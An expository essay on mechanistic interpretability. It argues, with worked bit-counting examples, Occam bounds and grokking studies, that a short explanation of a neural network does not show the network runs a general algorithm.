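# Why a short explanation of a neural network does not show that the network runs a general algorithm

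## What is being measured: explanations, covered inputs and description length

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. An automatic training procedure sets these so that the function gives good outputs on a collection of examples, but nobody writes down the steps that lead the trained network from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the parameters and the intermediate values the network computes. On narrow tasks, researchers sometimes succeed and can account for thousands of input-output pairs in a few lines. Such a short description does not show that the network runs a general algorithm that will keep giving right answers on untried inputs. People may infer that it does because the description is far shorter than a list of the inputs it accounts for, and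 a network that had merely stored the cases would seem to need the whole list.

This inference is appealing because of the step about storage. An arbitrary table needs new bits for every entry, because no entry can be worked out from the others, whereas a procedure has a fixed length however many cases it is run on. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) states the contrast formally for n training examples that a simple linear rule separates into two classes. A lookup table takes a number of bits proportional to n, while the rule takes a constant number. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, builds a philosophical account of understanding on the same contrast. On this account, a pattern in data is real when some finite description compresses the data better than enumeration does and also supports predictions with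 a reliability well above chance; a system that only memorises its training data achieves no genuine compression. Reasoning from shortness alone omits the requirement about prediction. Even with that requirement, a description that fits only the data already in hand can pass, because Freeborn accepts predictions of "existing or future data".

### One small task

Addition modulo 101 illustrates these terms. Each input is a pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 100, and the correct output is the remainder when a + b is divided by 101, so 70 and 80 give 49. There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats modular addition as the standard toy case for telling memorisation from rule learning, because the full table is finite and the rule is a single operation. Suppose a network trained on this task outputs one byte (8 bits, a number from 0 to 255),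 and a researcher has examined it only on the 51 × 51 = 2,601 pairs in which neither number exceeds 50.

Those 2,601 pairs are the *covered inputs*, meaning the inputs for which someone built an explanation or on which someone checked it against the network. An *explanation* is a description of how a network produces its outputs that is precise enough to predict the output for a given input. "The network has a feel for arithmetic" is too vague to count. The expression (a+b)%101, where % means taking the remainder, is precise enough, though it only outlines two steps. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code. At 8 bits per character, the expression takes 72 bits.

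A *lookup table* is a stored list of inputs with their outputs. For the covered inputs it takes 2,601 × 8 = 20,808 bits, even if the entries are in a fixed order so that the inputs need not be stored. It gives no answer for an input that is not on the list. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example with modulus 5, where a table of three labels has no entry for the unseen pair (2, 4).

A *general algorithm* is one procedure that gives the right output for every valid input of the task, including uncovered sizes and cases, up to the machine's stated limits. The expression (a+b)%101 is a general algorithm for this task. A *heuristic* is a rule that predicts the right answer on many inputs without carrying out the correct procedure. Plain a+b, which leaves out the remainder step, is a heuristic here. It is right on the 5,151 pairs whose sum is below 101 and wrong on the other 5,050.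 It is also right on every covered input, because two numbers no greater than 50 add up to at most 100, and it takes only 24 bits. In this notation, a search for the *shortest consistent program*, the program with the smallest description length that gives the right output on every covered input, would return the heuristic rather than the general algorithm.

The network might be doing neither and might instead have stored the 2,601 sums one by one. It would then contain a *structured table*, a lookup table whose entries follow a pattern, so that a short program can generate it. The same three characters would predict every entry. A table of this size would almost never have such a short description by chance, because there are 2^20,808 possible tables and fewer than 2^73 descriptions of 72 bits or less. The short description therefore shows that the outputs follow a pattern, but they follow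 it whether the network computes them or stores them.

Explanations of trained networks seldom fit perfectly, so any fair count must include the misfits. Statisticians have a standard way to do this, the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. Its simplest form is the *two-part code*. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes it as a transmission: a sender first transmits a model, then transmits the labels in a code based on that model, and chooses the model that makes the sum smallest. A pattern that repeats throughout the data can then go into the model once, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, and need not take up room in the code for the data again and again. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, carry the scheme over to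 networks. The network's own behaviour takes the place of the data, and the explanation takes the place of the model:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

Here L is a length in bits, and the last term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. Suppose the network departs from (a+b)%101 on 30 of the covered inputs. Identifying one pair among 2,601 takes 12 bits and giving the network's actual output takes 8, so the corrections take 600 bits and the whole code takes 672 (plus a few bits to state how many corrections follow). That is still about a thirtieth of the length of the table. If an explanation gives probabilities instead of definite predictions, and assigns probability q to the output the network produces, the correction takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is zero when q is 1 and one bit when q is ½.

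Both terms refer only to covered inputs, so two networks that agree on the 2,601 pairs get the same total from the same explanation, whatever they output for 70 and 80.

### Counting bits for a network

The two-part code was first used to choose a model for a dataset. An interpretability researcher already has a trained network and wants to know why that particular network behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a measure for this purpose in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It adds two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise of the explanation, roughly the number of things about the network that had to hold for the explanation to be correct. The second is the surprise that remains in the behaviour once someone has the explanation.

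ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit made of logic gates, with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs and one output. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two tree-shaped halves, each with seven AND and OR gates. Each half takes the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The layout looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

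Without an explanation, either output is possible for each of the 2⁸ = 256 inputs, so specifying the outputs takes one bit per input. The description length is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, the same total as a table of them.

Now suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. On random inputs an OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each TRUE now takes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, instead of 1. The total drops to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits. This explanation makes the behaviour less surprising but doesn't prove it, because a final OR gate can still output FALSE on some inputs.

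The NOT gates have a pattern too. Each input to a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the leftmost layer exactly one of the two always carries a NOT, and in every later layer either both do or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, 8 that differ and 7 that match, and recording them brings the length of the explanation to 16 bits. The pattern makes corresponding wires in the two halves tend to carry opposite values. Their correlation is −1 at the leftmost layer and halves at each of the next three, reaching −0.125 at the inputs to the final gate. It halves because the opposition survives only where one gate is an AND and its counterpart an OR, and nobody has noticed yet which pairs are like that. The chance that both inputs to the final gate are FALSE is therefore 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, the chance of TRUE is 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125)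 ≈ 107.17 bits. Adding 15 bits to the explanation saves barely more than 15 bits elsewhere, so a true and quite detailed observation about the wiring reduces the total by almost nothing by itself.

It becomes useful at the next step, which records that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and the other way round. Recording this for the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits, bringing the explanation to 23 bits. By De Morgan's laws (the negation of "A and B" is "not A, or not B"), the bottom half computes the negation of the top half, and anything joined by OR to its own negation is TRUE. No surprise is left in the behaviour, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits, and this time the explanation is also a proof.

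There is almost certainly no explanation of this circuit with lower total surprise, because its designer chose the top half at random, negated a copy of it and joined the two with an OR gate, so any further pattern would be a fluke. ARC's general rule is to stop looking when the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, since there is then no reason to expect a better explanation.

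The method also works on a trained network, provided the network is tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies it to one with 10 parameters, which takes two numbers and outputs the position of the smaller. The network's decision depends on a function that is linear on each of six regions of the input plane. Checking the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Checking which of two coefficients is larger in four of the regions takes another 4. In the remaining two regions the coefficients must agree to within one part in 2¹¹, and checking that takes about 22. The total is around 40 bits, and the explanation predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. ARC considers this total plausibly equal to the optimisation that training applied, and so counts the explanation as a full understanding under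 the stopping rule. The same region-by-region analysis would not count as one for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The largest network in the collection that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. For most practical purposes, ARC now prefers to compare the accuracy of an estimate with the computing time used to produce it.

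ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation of memorised facts if no shorter explanation exists, though one that draws on how the network generalises may be shorter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) seems less tolerant of lookup tables. It describes a hypothetical decomposition of a network's weights that invents a separate component for each training example. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own example and counts as irrelevant on all the others. The result is exact on the training data but amounts to "a giant lookup table", which is useless on new data and doesn't show how the network computed anything. The two positions are broadly compatible, because a table is the right explanation of a network that stores its cases, but not of one that uses shared machinery the table leaves out.

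Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's post, used the Boolean circuit to explain how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length. If the dataset is the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, minimum description length selects a circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. That model is simpler than the 23-bit explanation and just as accurate, but it describes only the original circuit's behaviour, without its mechanism.

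The omission does no harm while all 256 inputs are covered. But if someone had run the circuit on only 100 of them, "Always TRUE" would fit those results equally well even if the circuit output FALSE on the next input. The 23-bit explanation is longer, but it describes gates and wires that anyone can inspect, so it shows what the circuit outputs on the other 156 inputs without running them. Hilton similarly observes that the best explanation of the weaker fact that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs is probably still the 23-bit one, which then shows that the figure is 100%.

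Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn against treating every compression as an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand its contents. They also distinguish two kinds of *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what the network does, whether or not the network is right. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate steps of the explanation match the intermediate values inside the network. The explanation "Always TRUE" is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

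Each of these counts depends on the code chosen for the description. Hilton acknowledges that counting the OR gate as 1 bit depends on a somewhat arbitrary decision to consider only AND and OR gates. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that the precision chosen for a network's parameters affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code.

Most current methods count something other than total bits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) count the connections, or edges, in a *circuit*, which in this field means a small part of a network that is claimed to carry out one task. Bushnaq and colleagues count the pieces of the network's parameters that matter each time it processes an input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) count the arithmetic steps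 in a proof of the network's accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues call their quantity "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

### Two questions about new inputs

On inputs outside the covered set, it is easy to confuse whether the network does the task correctly with whether the explanation still describes the network. The second question is only about whether the explanation matches the network, so its answer doesn't depend on what the correct output is.

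Any combination of answers is possible. The following four cases illustrate this with the modular addition task, using the pair 70 and 80, for which the correct output is 49.

| Explanation | Its prediction | Network's output | Is the network right? | Does the explanation describe the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a+b)%101 | 49 | 49 | yes | yes |
| a+b | 150 | 49 | yes | no |
| a+b | 150 | 150 | no | yes |
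| (a+b)%101 | 49 | 12 | no | no |

All four cases can occur with perfect agreement between explanation, network and task on the 2,601 covered inputs, because (a+b)%101 and a+b are equal on all of them. The bottom row is probably the most misleading. Its explanation is a correct procedure for the task and takes only 72 bits, which makes it tempting to infer that the network runs that procedure in general, but the network does not follow it outside the covered inputs. A network that had stored the 2,601 sums and produced arbitrary outputs elsewhere would belong in that row.

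Gao and colleagues trained a language model on Python code and isolated the circuit that determines whether it closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the explanation implies that the model will misjudge long lists. When the researchers tested longer lists, the complete model did fail on them. The short explanation still describes the network on these inputs, but it describes a heuristic that doesn't generalize to them.

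The scope of either question depends on which new inputs someone has in mind. New inputs are *in distribution* when they come from the same source as the covered ones and *out of distribution* when they come from a different one. If the researcher in the addition example had checked only 500 of the 2,601 pairs, picked at random, the other 2,101 would be in distribution. The pair 70 and 80 is out of distribution whether the researcher checks 500 pairs or all of them, because the source never yields a number above 50. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to a network only over a stated distribution of inputs. Gauderis and colleagues adopt the same definition and add that the match may be approximate.

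Claiming that a network runs a general algorithm means claiming both that the procedure in the explanation is correct for every valid input and that the network follows it on every valid input. We can check whether (a+b)%101 is a correct procedure using arithmetic alone, but we have to examine the network to learn whether it follows that procedure at 70 and 80. The expression's description length is 72 bits either way. To test whether the network is right on new inputs, a researcher needs the right answers but no explanation. Testing whether the explanation still holds requires only the explanation and the network, so this test is possible even on tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

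## What a short explanation does certify about inputs like those covered

Suppose a researcher draws 100,000 inputs at random from some source, runs a fully trained network on them, and finds a 1,000-bit explanation that predicts every output. The researcher can then be 99% confident that the explanation disagrees with the network on at most about 0.7% of future inputs from that source. This follows from the Occam bound, which dates to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives a short proof that uses only counting and elementary probability.

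### Deriving the bound

Let m be the number of inputs checked. An explanation's disagreement rate is the probability that it mispredicts the network's output on a fresh input from the source. An explanation with a high disagreement rate may have passed all m checks by luck.

Any single explanation with a disagreement rate above ε is very unlikely to match the network on every sampled input. It matches on one random input with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m independent inputs with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With ε = 0.7% and m = 100,000, this bound is e^(−700), or about 1 in 10^304.

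But the researcher found the explanation by searching, and a long enough search will turn up something that fits by luck, so we need to count the candidates. If the code is self-terminating, meaning that no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one, then at most 2^L descriptions have L bits or fewer. This is because padding each description to exactly L bits gives a different string for each one, and only 2^L strings of that length exist. For L = 1,000, this limit is about 10^301.

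The last step uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that some explanation of at most L bits has a disagreement rate above ε and still passes all m checks is therefore at most 2^L × e^(−εm). In the example, 10^301 candidates each have a chance of 1 in 10^304, which adds up to about 1 in 1,000. Setting the expression equal to a chosen failure probability d and solving for ε gives

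ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m

where ln is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − d, every explanation of at most L bits that matches the network on all m inputs has a disagreement rate of at most ε. For L = 1,000, m = 100,000 and d = 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6 ≈ 698, and ε is about 0.70%.

Langford divides d among the explanations in proportion to 2^(−length), so the researcher can use the length of whatever explanation the search produces, without setting L in advance. Another version of the bound covers imperfect explanations. If the 1,000-bit explanation had mispredicted 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs, an observed rate of 1%, the bound on its disagreement rate would be about 2.7%.

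The term with L accounts for the search over candidate explanations. If a researcher writes the explanation down before drawing the inputs, there is only one candidate, so that term drops out and the bound becomes ln(1/d)/m, regardless of the explanation's length. With 1,000 fresh inputs and no mismatches, the bound is 0.46%, which is stronger than the 0.70% from 100,000 inputs that the researcher had already used to find the explanation. Shortness is valuable when fresh inputs are scarce, because it lets the researcher use the same inputs to find an explanation and to check it. Interpretability researchers can often run the network on more inputs easily, and then a fresh test is better evidence.

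### Conditions on the code and the inputs

The researcher has to fix the code before seeing the outputs. Otherwise, they could invent a code in which a single bit stands for a whole table of 100,000 outputs, and the formula would give a tiny, meaningless ε.

The inputs must also be independent draws from the source, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. In Langford's setting, the explanation has to match labels that come with the data. Here it has to match a network's outputs, so the network must also be finished before anyone draws the inputs, which rules out using its own training examples. Suppose a network for addition modulo 101 has stored the sums for 2,000 randomly chosen training pairs and produces arbitrary outputs for the other 8,201. The expression (a+b)%101 matches it on all 2,000. With one more character to mark its end, the expression takes 80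 bits, and the formula would give a disagreement rate of at most 3.0%. The true rate on new draws from all 10,201 pairs is about 80%. The proof fails because the training pairs determined what the network does, so the match on those pairs was not due to chance. Testing the expression on a few dozen fresh pairs would reveal the problem.

When the conditions hold, the bound distinguishes short explanations from arbitrary tables. A table with one byte per output has L = 8m, so the limit, L ln 2 / m, is about 550%, and a limit above 100% excludes nothing. With one-bit outputs the limit is 69%, which is still worse than guessing by coin toss. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the table grows in proportion to m. A 1,000-bit explanation of 100,000 outputs therefore rules out an arbitrary table for practical purposes, though the table could still be a structured one.

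### Few candidates rather than simple ones

Shalizi (2010) argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the proof of the bound relies only on there being few short strings, not on their simplicity. Any other small set of candidates would work as well, so the bound does not show that simple explanations are more likely to be true.

As an example, Shalizi assigns a serial number to every possible classification rule and keeps only the rules whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no greater than the number of data points. With 1,000 data points, 168 rules remain. For p = 7 the serial number already has almost 700,000 digits, so most of these rules must be extremely long and complicated programs. Yet if one of them classifies all 1,000 points correctly, the same union bound limits its error rate to (ln 168 + ln 100)/1,000, or about 1.0%, with 99% confidence.

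"Rule number 7^(7^7)" is itself a short description, but this supports Shalizi's point rather than undermining it. Committing to a small set of candidates in advance creates a code in which every candidate has a short name. The bound depends on that commitment and does not assume that networks, or anything else, tend to follow simple rules.

Daniel Herrmann used the same body of theory to argue for "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour the most complex hypotheses and learn just as efficiently. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm that rule out any such counterpart. Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but still considers Herrmann's algorithms well defined. Like the original Occam algorithms, they depend on how one chooses to represent the hypotheses.

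On either view, the proof compares only outputs, so it supports an explanation's behavioural faithfulness on new draws and not its explanatory faithfulness.

### Where the guarantee ends

The addition example shows that the bound implies little about other sources. Suppose the researcher draws 500 pairs at random from those in which neither number exceeds 50, and the network outputs the correct sums. Both (a+b)%101 and the heuristic a+b match every output. Including end markers, the full expression takes 80 bits and the heuristic takes 32, so at 99% confidence the bound is 12.0% for the full expression and 5.4% for the heuristic. The heuristic gets the stronger guarantee because it is shorter, and that guarantee is sound because the source never yields a pair on which the two expressions differ.

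If a new source overlaps with the old one, part of the guarantee carries over. Suppose that no input is more than B times as likely under the new source as under the old one. The disagreement rate under the new source is the sum of the new probabilities of all inputs on which explanation and network differ. Each of these is at most B times the old probability, so the whole sum is at most B times the old disagreement rate:

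ε(new) ≤ B × ε(old)

Suppose that long lists make up 1% of the old source and all of the new one, and that all long lists are equally likely within each source. Every long list is then 100 times as likely as before, so B = 100 and the bound rises from 0.70% to about 70%. The original check does not rule out this worst case, in which all the disagreements are on long lists and make up 0.7% of the old draws and 70% of the new ones. If B is above about 143, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing.

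No finite B exists for an input that the old source never yields. If the new source picks evenly from all 10,201 pairs in the addition task, the explanation could be wrong on all 7,600 pairs that contain a number above 50 without violating the bound. More draws from the old source reduce the disagreement rate on the other 2,601 pairs but not on these 7,600. Changing the explanation's length doesn't help either, because L affects only ε(old).

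### When the network itself is short

The same proof works with the network as the candidate and the correct answers as the target. L is then the length of the network's description, and the bound limits how often the network is wrong. The training inputs can serve as the checks this time, because the correct answers do not depend on which inputs were drawn.

Theorists have connected compression and learning in both directions. Blumer and colleagues showed that if an algorithm can reliably compress the data from a class of rules, then that class is learnable from random examples. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse. If a class is learnable from random examples, and adding a list of exceptions to a rule in the class always gives another rule in the class, then a compressing algorithm for it exists. In their result, the length of the compressed rule depended on the confidence level. *On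 the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, apply the counting argument to neural networks. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions, addition and comparison, and show how to turn any program in it into a network. A loop becomes a repeated block of layers, which their encoding writes once, with a count, so a short program gives a network with a short description. The shortest network that fits all the training examples can't be longer than the network built from the program, which also fits them, so both belong to the same limited set of short networks. Two networks in this set that differ on many inputs are unlikely to agree on every training example. These two agree on all of them, so by the theorem they probably agree on nearly all test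 inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs.

The main example is recognising prime numbers. The training data are n numbers picked at random from 1 to N, each labelled prime or not prime, and the test number is picked the same way. The shortest network that fits the data gives a wrong answer with probability at most C ln N / n, where C is a constant. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong with probability of about 1/ln N. The guarantee is better than that only when n is larger than about C(ln N)². The (ln N)² factor grows very slowly with N, but C is large. The general formula for the bound contains the cube of the number of program statements and the square of the number of variables, which for the prime program comes to 11³ × 9², or about 108,000. The example is therefore more useful for showing how the error shrinks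 as n grows than for estimating how many training numbers would be enough.

Chatterjee and Sudijono also note that when the training numbers include no primes, the shortest network that fits them always outputs 0, for "not prime". If the source yields only composite numbers, this network classifies every future draw correctly, even though it is wrong on every prime. They extend the theorem to data with some wrong labels, though with a higher error rate, and state that it does not cover inputs longer than those in training.

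Nobody can use the theorem directly on an ordinary network, because finding the shortest network would take a brute-force search and the theorem does not apply to networks produced by gradient-based training. We need experiments to find out whether those networks generalize better when they are more compressible.

### Measurements on trained networks

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* reports a large experiment of this kind. It uses a prequential code, which avoids writing out the network's parameters. A sender transmits the training labels in blocks, encoding each block with the probabilities of a network trained on all the earlier blocks. The receiver trains an identical network on the labels received so far, and so can decode the next block. Early blocks take more bits than later ones because the network has learned little. The *prequential regret* is the total length of this transmission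 minus the length of the same labels encoded with the final network's probabilities. It counts the extra bits needed while the network was still learning. The average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters, under a condition that nobody can check directly for real networks.

The experiment covered 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed in depth, training settings, random seed and the sample of 15,000 training images. Among those that reached at least 85% accuracy in training, higher regret went with a larger generalization gap, the difference between performance on training images and on test images. The correlation was 0.92. An earlier measure of how much information the parameters hold about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss. On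 CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation between regret and the generalization gap was also above 0.9 across 99 networks. In both cases, the test images were held-out images from the same collection as the training images.

These correlations compare many networks trained on one task and don't give an error rate for any particular network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* also derives an error bound from the regret, for a pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set, but the version for deterministic training never excludes any outcome, so the real evidence is the correlations. If the pool contains as many wrong answers as the test set has examples, a random split puts them all in the test set with a probability of one divided by the number of possible splits. The theorem excludes only outcomes rarer than that, so it always allows every test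 answer to be wrong.

Regret counts all the information the network takes in, including information that is useless on new inputs. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) changes the second term to isolate the useful part. Excess description length is the length of the sequential transmission minus the number of bits needed to encode the same number of new labels with the final network, measured on test examples from the training distribution. Suppose a network memorises labels decided by coin tosses. Each label takes about one bit to transmit the first time and almost none with the final network, so the regret is about one bit per label. A new label still takes about one bit with the final network, so the excess description length is close to zero.

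Some networks go from storing answers to computing them within a single training run. In *grokking*, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples, does badly on held-out examples for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tracked the compressed size of networks through this change as they learned arithmetic modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible equations for each operation. The networks trained on 20% of the equations for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. The held-out equations came from the same set of possible equations.

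Compressing the parameter file directly shows almost nothing, because most of the file is random noise from initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore rounded the parameters and simplified the weight matrices as far as a set tolerance on the training loss allowed, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size rose while the network memorised its training equations, peaked, and fell as accuracy on the held-out equations improved. Networks trained without regularization, the usual penalties on large or complicated parameters, remained highly complex and never generalized.

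The fall in size fits the Occam bound qualitatively, but DeMoss and colleagues report that none of their networks came close enough for a meaningful bound. With 2,553 training equations and 99% confidence, the bound is below 100% only if the whole network compresses to under about 3,700 bits, or 460 bytes. The short explanation certifies far more here than the compressed network does. If a researcher wrote down (a+b)%113, then checked it against the finished addition network on 1,000 random pairs and found no mismatch, they would have a limit of 0.46% on the disagreement rate.

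Two other groups found a similar fall with different measures of complexity. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimated how many separate linear functions a network uses across its inputs. They trained networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four items, and on XOR applied to five-digit binary numbers, where each output digit is 1 if the two input digits differ. For each task, they trained on 80% of all possible inputs and tested on the other 20%. The estimate fell steadily between memorization and generalization, roughly in proportion to the loss on the test inputs.

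In the XOR task, after the network had already generalized, the complexity estimate rose again from about 15 to about 20, then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two correct solutions. One handles all four combinations of input digits separately, which makes 20 cases over five digits. The other treats 0,1 and 1,0 as the same case, which makes 15. The researchers did not examine the network's mechanism to confirm this. If they are right, a network can become more complex without getting worse at the task, so a change in complexity is at most a rough guide to a change in accuracy.

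Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, repeated the exercise with a much deeper network, a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97. They reduced each parameter to one of four levels, cut the parameter matrices into four-by-four blocks, and gave a low score to blocks that small random programs often print. The total score stayed high until about step 1,000 of training, fell sharply over the next 9,000 steps as the network began to generalize, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then, layers 16 to 31 could be bypassed with almost no loss of accuracy. The test inputs were again pairs from the table that supplied the training pairs. The network could hardly have been tested on larger numbers, because its vocabulary contains only the numbers from 0 to 96, an operation sign and an equals sign.

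## Checking whether a short explanation describes a lookup table

An explanation too short to describe an arbitrary lookup table can still describe a table whose entries follow a pattern. The explanation only has to state the pattern, while the network has to store every entry.

*An Analogy for Interpretability* illustrates this with chess. A program could build a complete table of best moves by following every possible line of play to its end, then working backwards and marking each position with the best result available to the player whose turn it is. No computer could finish, because the number of lines grows exponentially, from 20 possible first moves to 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three. Yet the procedure fits in a paragraph, and that paragraph also fully describes the table. A player who reads moves from the table would play identically to one who runs the search, and the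 same short description would fit both.

A comment on the essay adds that the table's description stays short only if the program chooses between equally good moves by a simple rule, such as picking the one that comes first in the alphabet. If it picks at random, the description must record each choice, which takes at least one bit for every position with a tie. The moves in both tables are equally good, so the length of a table's description is a poor guide to the quality of its moves.

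### Addition with and without a loop

The chess table covers every legal position, so you couldn't tell from any game whether a player was using it. Addition is different because numbers can always get longer, so no finite table can cover every sum.

A table for adding two 8-bit numbers (0 to 255) has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries. The largest sum is 510, so each entry needs 9 bits and the whole table takes 589,824. One line of the programming language Python generates it:

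`[a+b for a in range(256) for b in range(256)]`

At 8 bits per character, this line takes 360 bits, less than 1/1,600 of the table's length. But a machine that stores the table has no entry for 256 + 1, because 256 is a 9-bit number. If the machine reads only the last eight bits of each number, it treats 256 as 0 and outputs 1.

The description is much easier to extend than the machine. Changing 256 to 512 in the line of code adds no characters, but the table for 9-bit numbers has 262,144 entries of 10 bits each, so extending the machine means adding about two million bits.

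A much smaller table covers a single column of a binary sum. Its inputs are one digit from each number and the carry from the previous column, and its outputs are the digit to write and the carry to pass on. It has eight two-bit entries, or 16 bits. To add two numbers, a machine starts at the right with a carry of 0, looks up the column, writes the digit, and moves left with the new carry. When no digits remain, it writes the last carry. For 256 + 1, it goes through nine columns instead of eight and gets 257.

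The IBM 1620, a commercial computer, worked in much this way. It did decimal addition with a table of 100 stored digits, one for each pair of digits from 0 to 9. According to a manual from IBM (1965), a mark on a stored digit indicated a carry. To add 36 and 59, the machine looked up 6 and 9 and found a 5 marked with a carry, then added the 3, the 5 and the carry to get 9, giving 95. It worked from right to left until it reached a mark on the leftmost digit. An addition took 160 microseconds plus 80 for each digit. The 1620 could add numbers of any length that fitted in its memory, which held between 20,000 and 60,000 digits, so by the definition used here it ran a general algorithm that included a lookup table.

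A table or a loop in an explanation therefore does little to show whether the network runs a general algorithm. The Python line has two loops, but both finish filling the table before the machine receives its first input. The column-by-column adder runs its loop during every addition, with one round per digit. Only this second kind of loop lets a machine handle longer numbers than its builder prepared for. When a short explanation of a network contains a repeated step, the researcher has to find out whether the network carries out that step or whether the step only describes a pattern in what the network has stored.

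### Modular addition, where the table can be complete

Addition modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. A machine that stores the full table and a machine that computes (a+b)%59 are both right on all of them. There are no other inputs, such as longer ones, on which the two could differ.

Networks that learn this task can use quite different mechanisms to compute the same function. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) credits a 2022 study with discovering that small transformers (the type of network behind language models) generalize on modular addition when they represent the numbers as points on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways of using such a circle.

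In both, the network stores a point for each number from 0 to 58. The point for a lies at an angle of wa, where w is a fixed step of 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The "Clock" mechanism, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network does this by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

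It then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The "Pizza" mechanism takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. The score for c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

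The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two points are nearly opposite each other, this distance is small and the slice is hard to identify. On a circle of 12 numbers, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, so in exact arithmetic the Pizza gives the right answer for every pair.

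Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention (the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions) and one with its attention held constant. To tell the Clock and Pizza mechanisms apart, they first measured how small changes to each input's point affected the scores. A Pizza network averages the two points, so changing either one should affect the scores in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the other. They then reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle and compared its scores with each mechanism's formula. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

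With one circle, that network was right on 32.8% of pairs. With three circles of different spacing, it was right on 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, or used arrangements that were not circular. Small changes in a network's width or attention could change which mechanism it used.

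A perfect Clock algorithm, a perfect Pizza algorithm and a stored table all output (a+b)%59, so the answers alone can't show which one a trained network uses.

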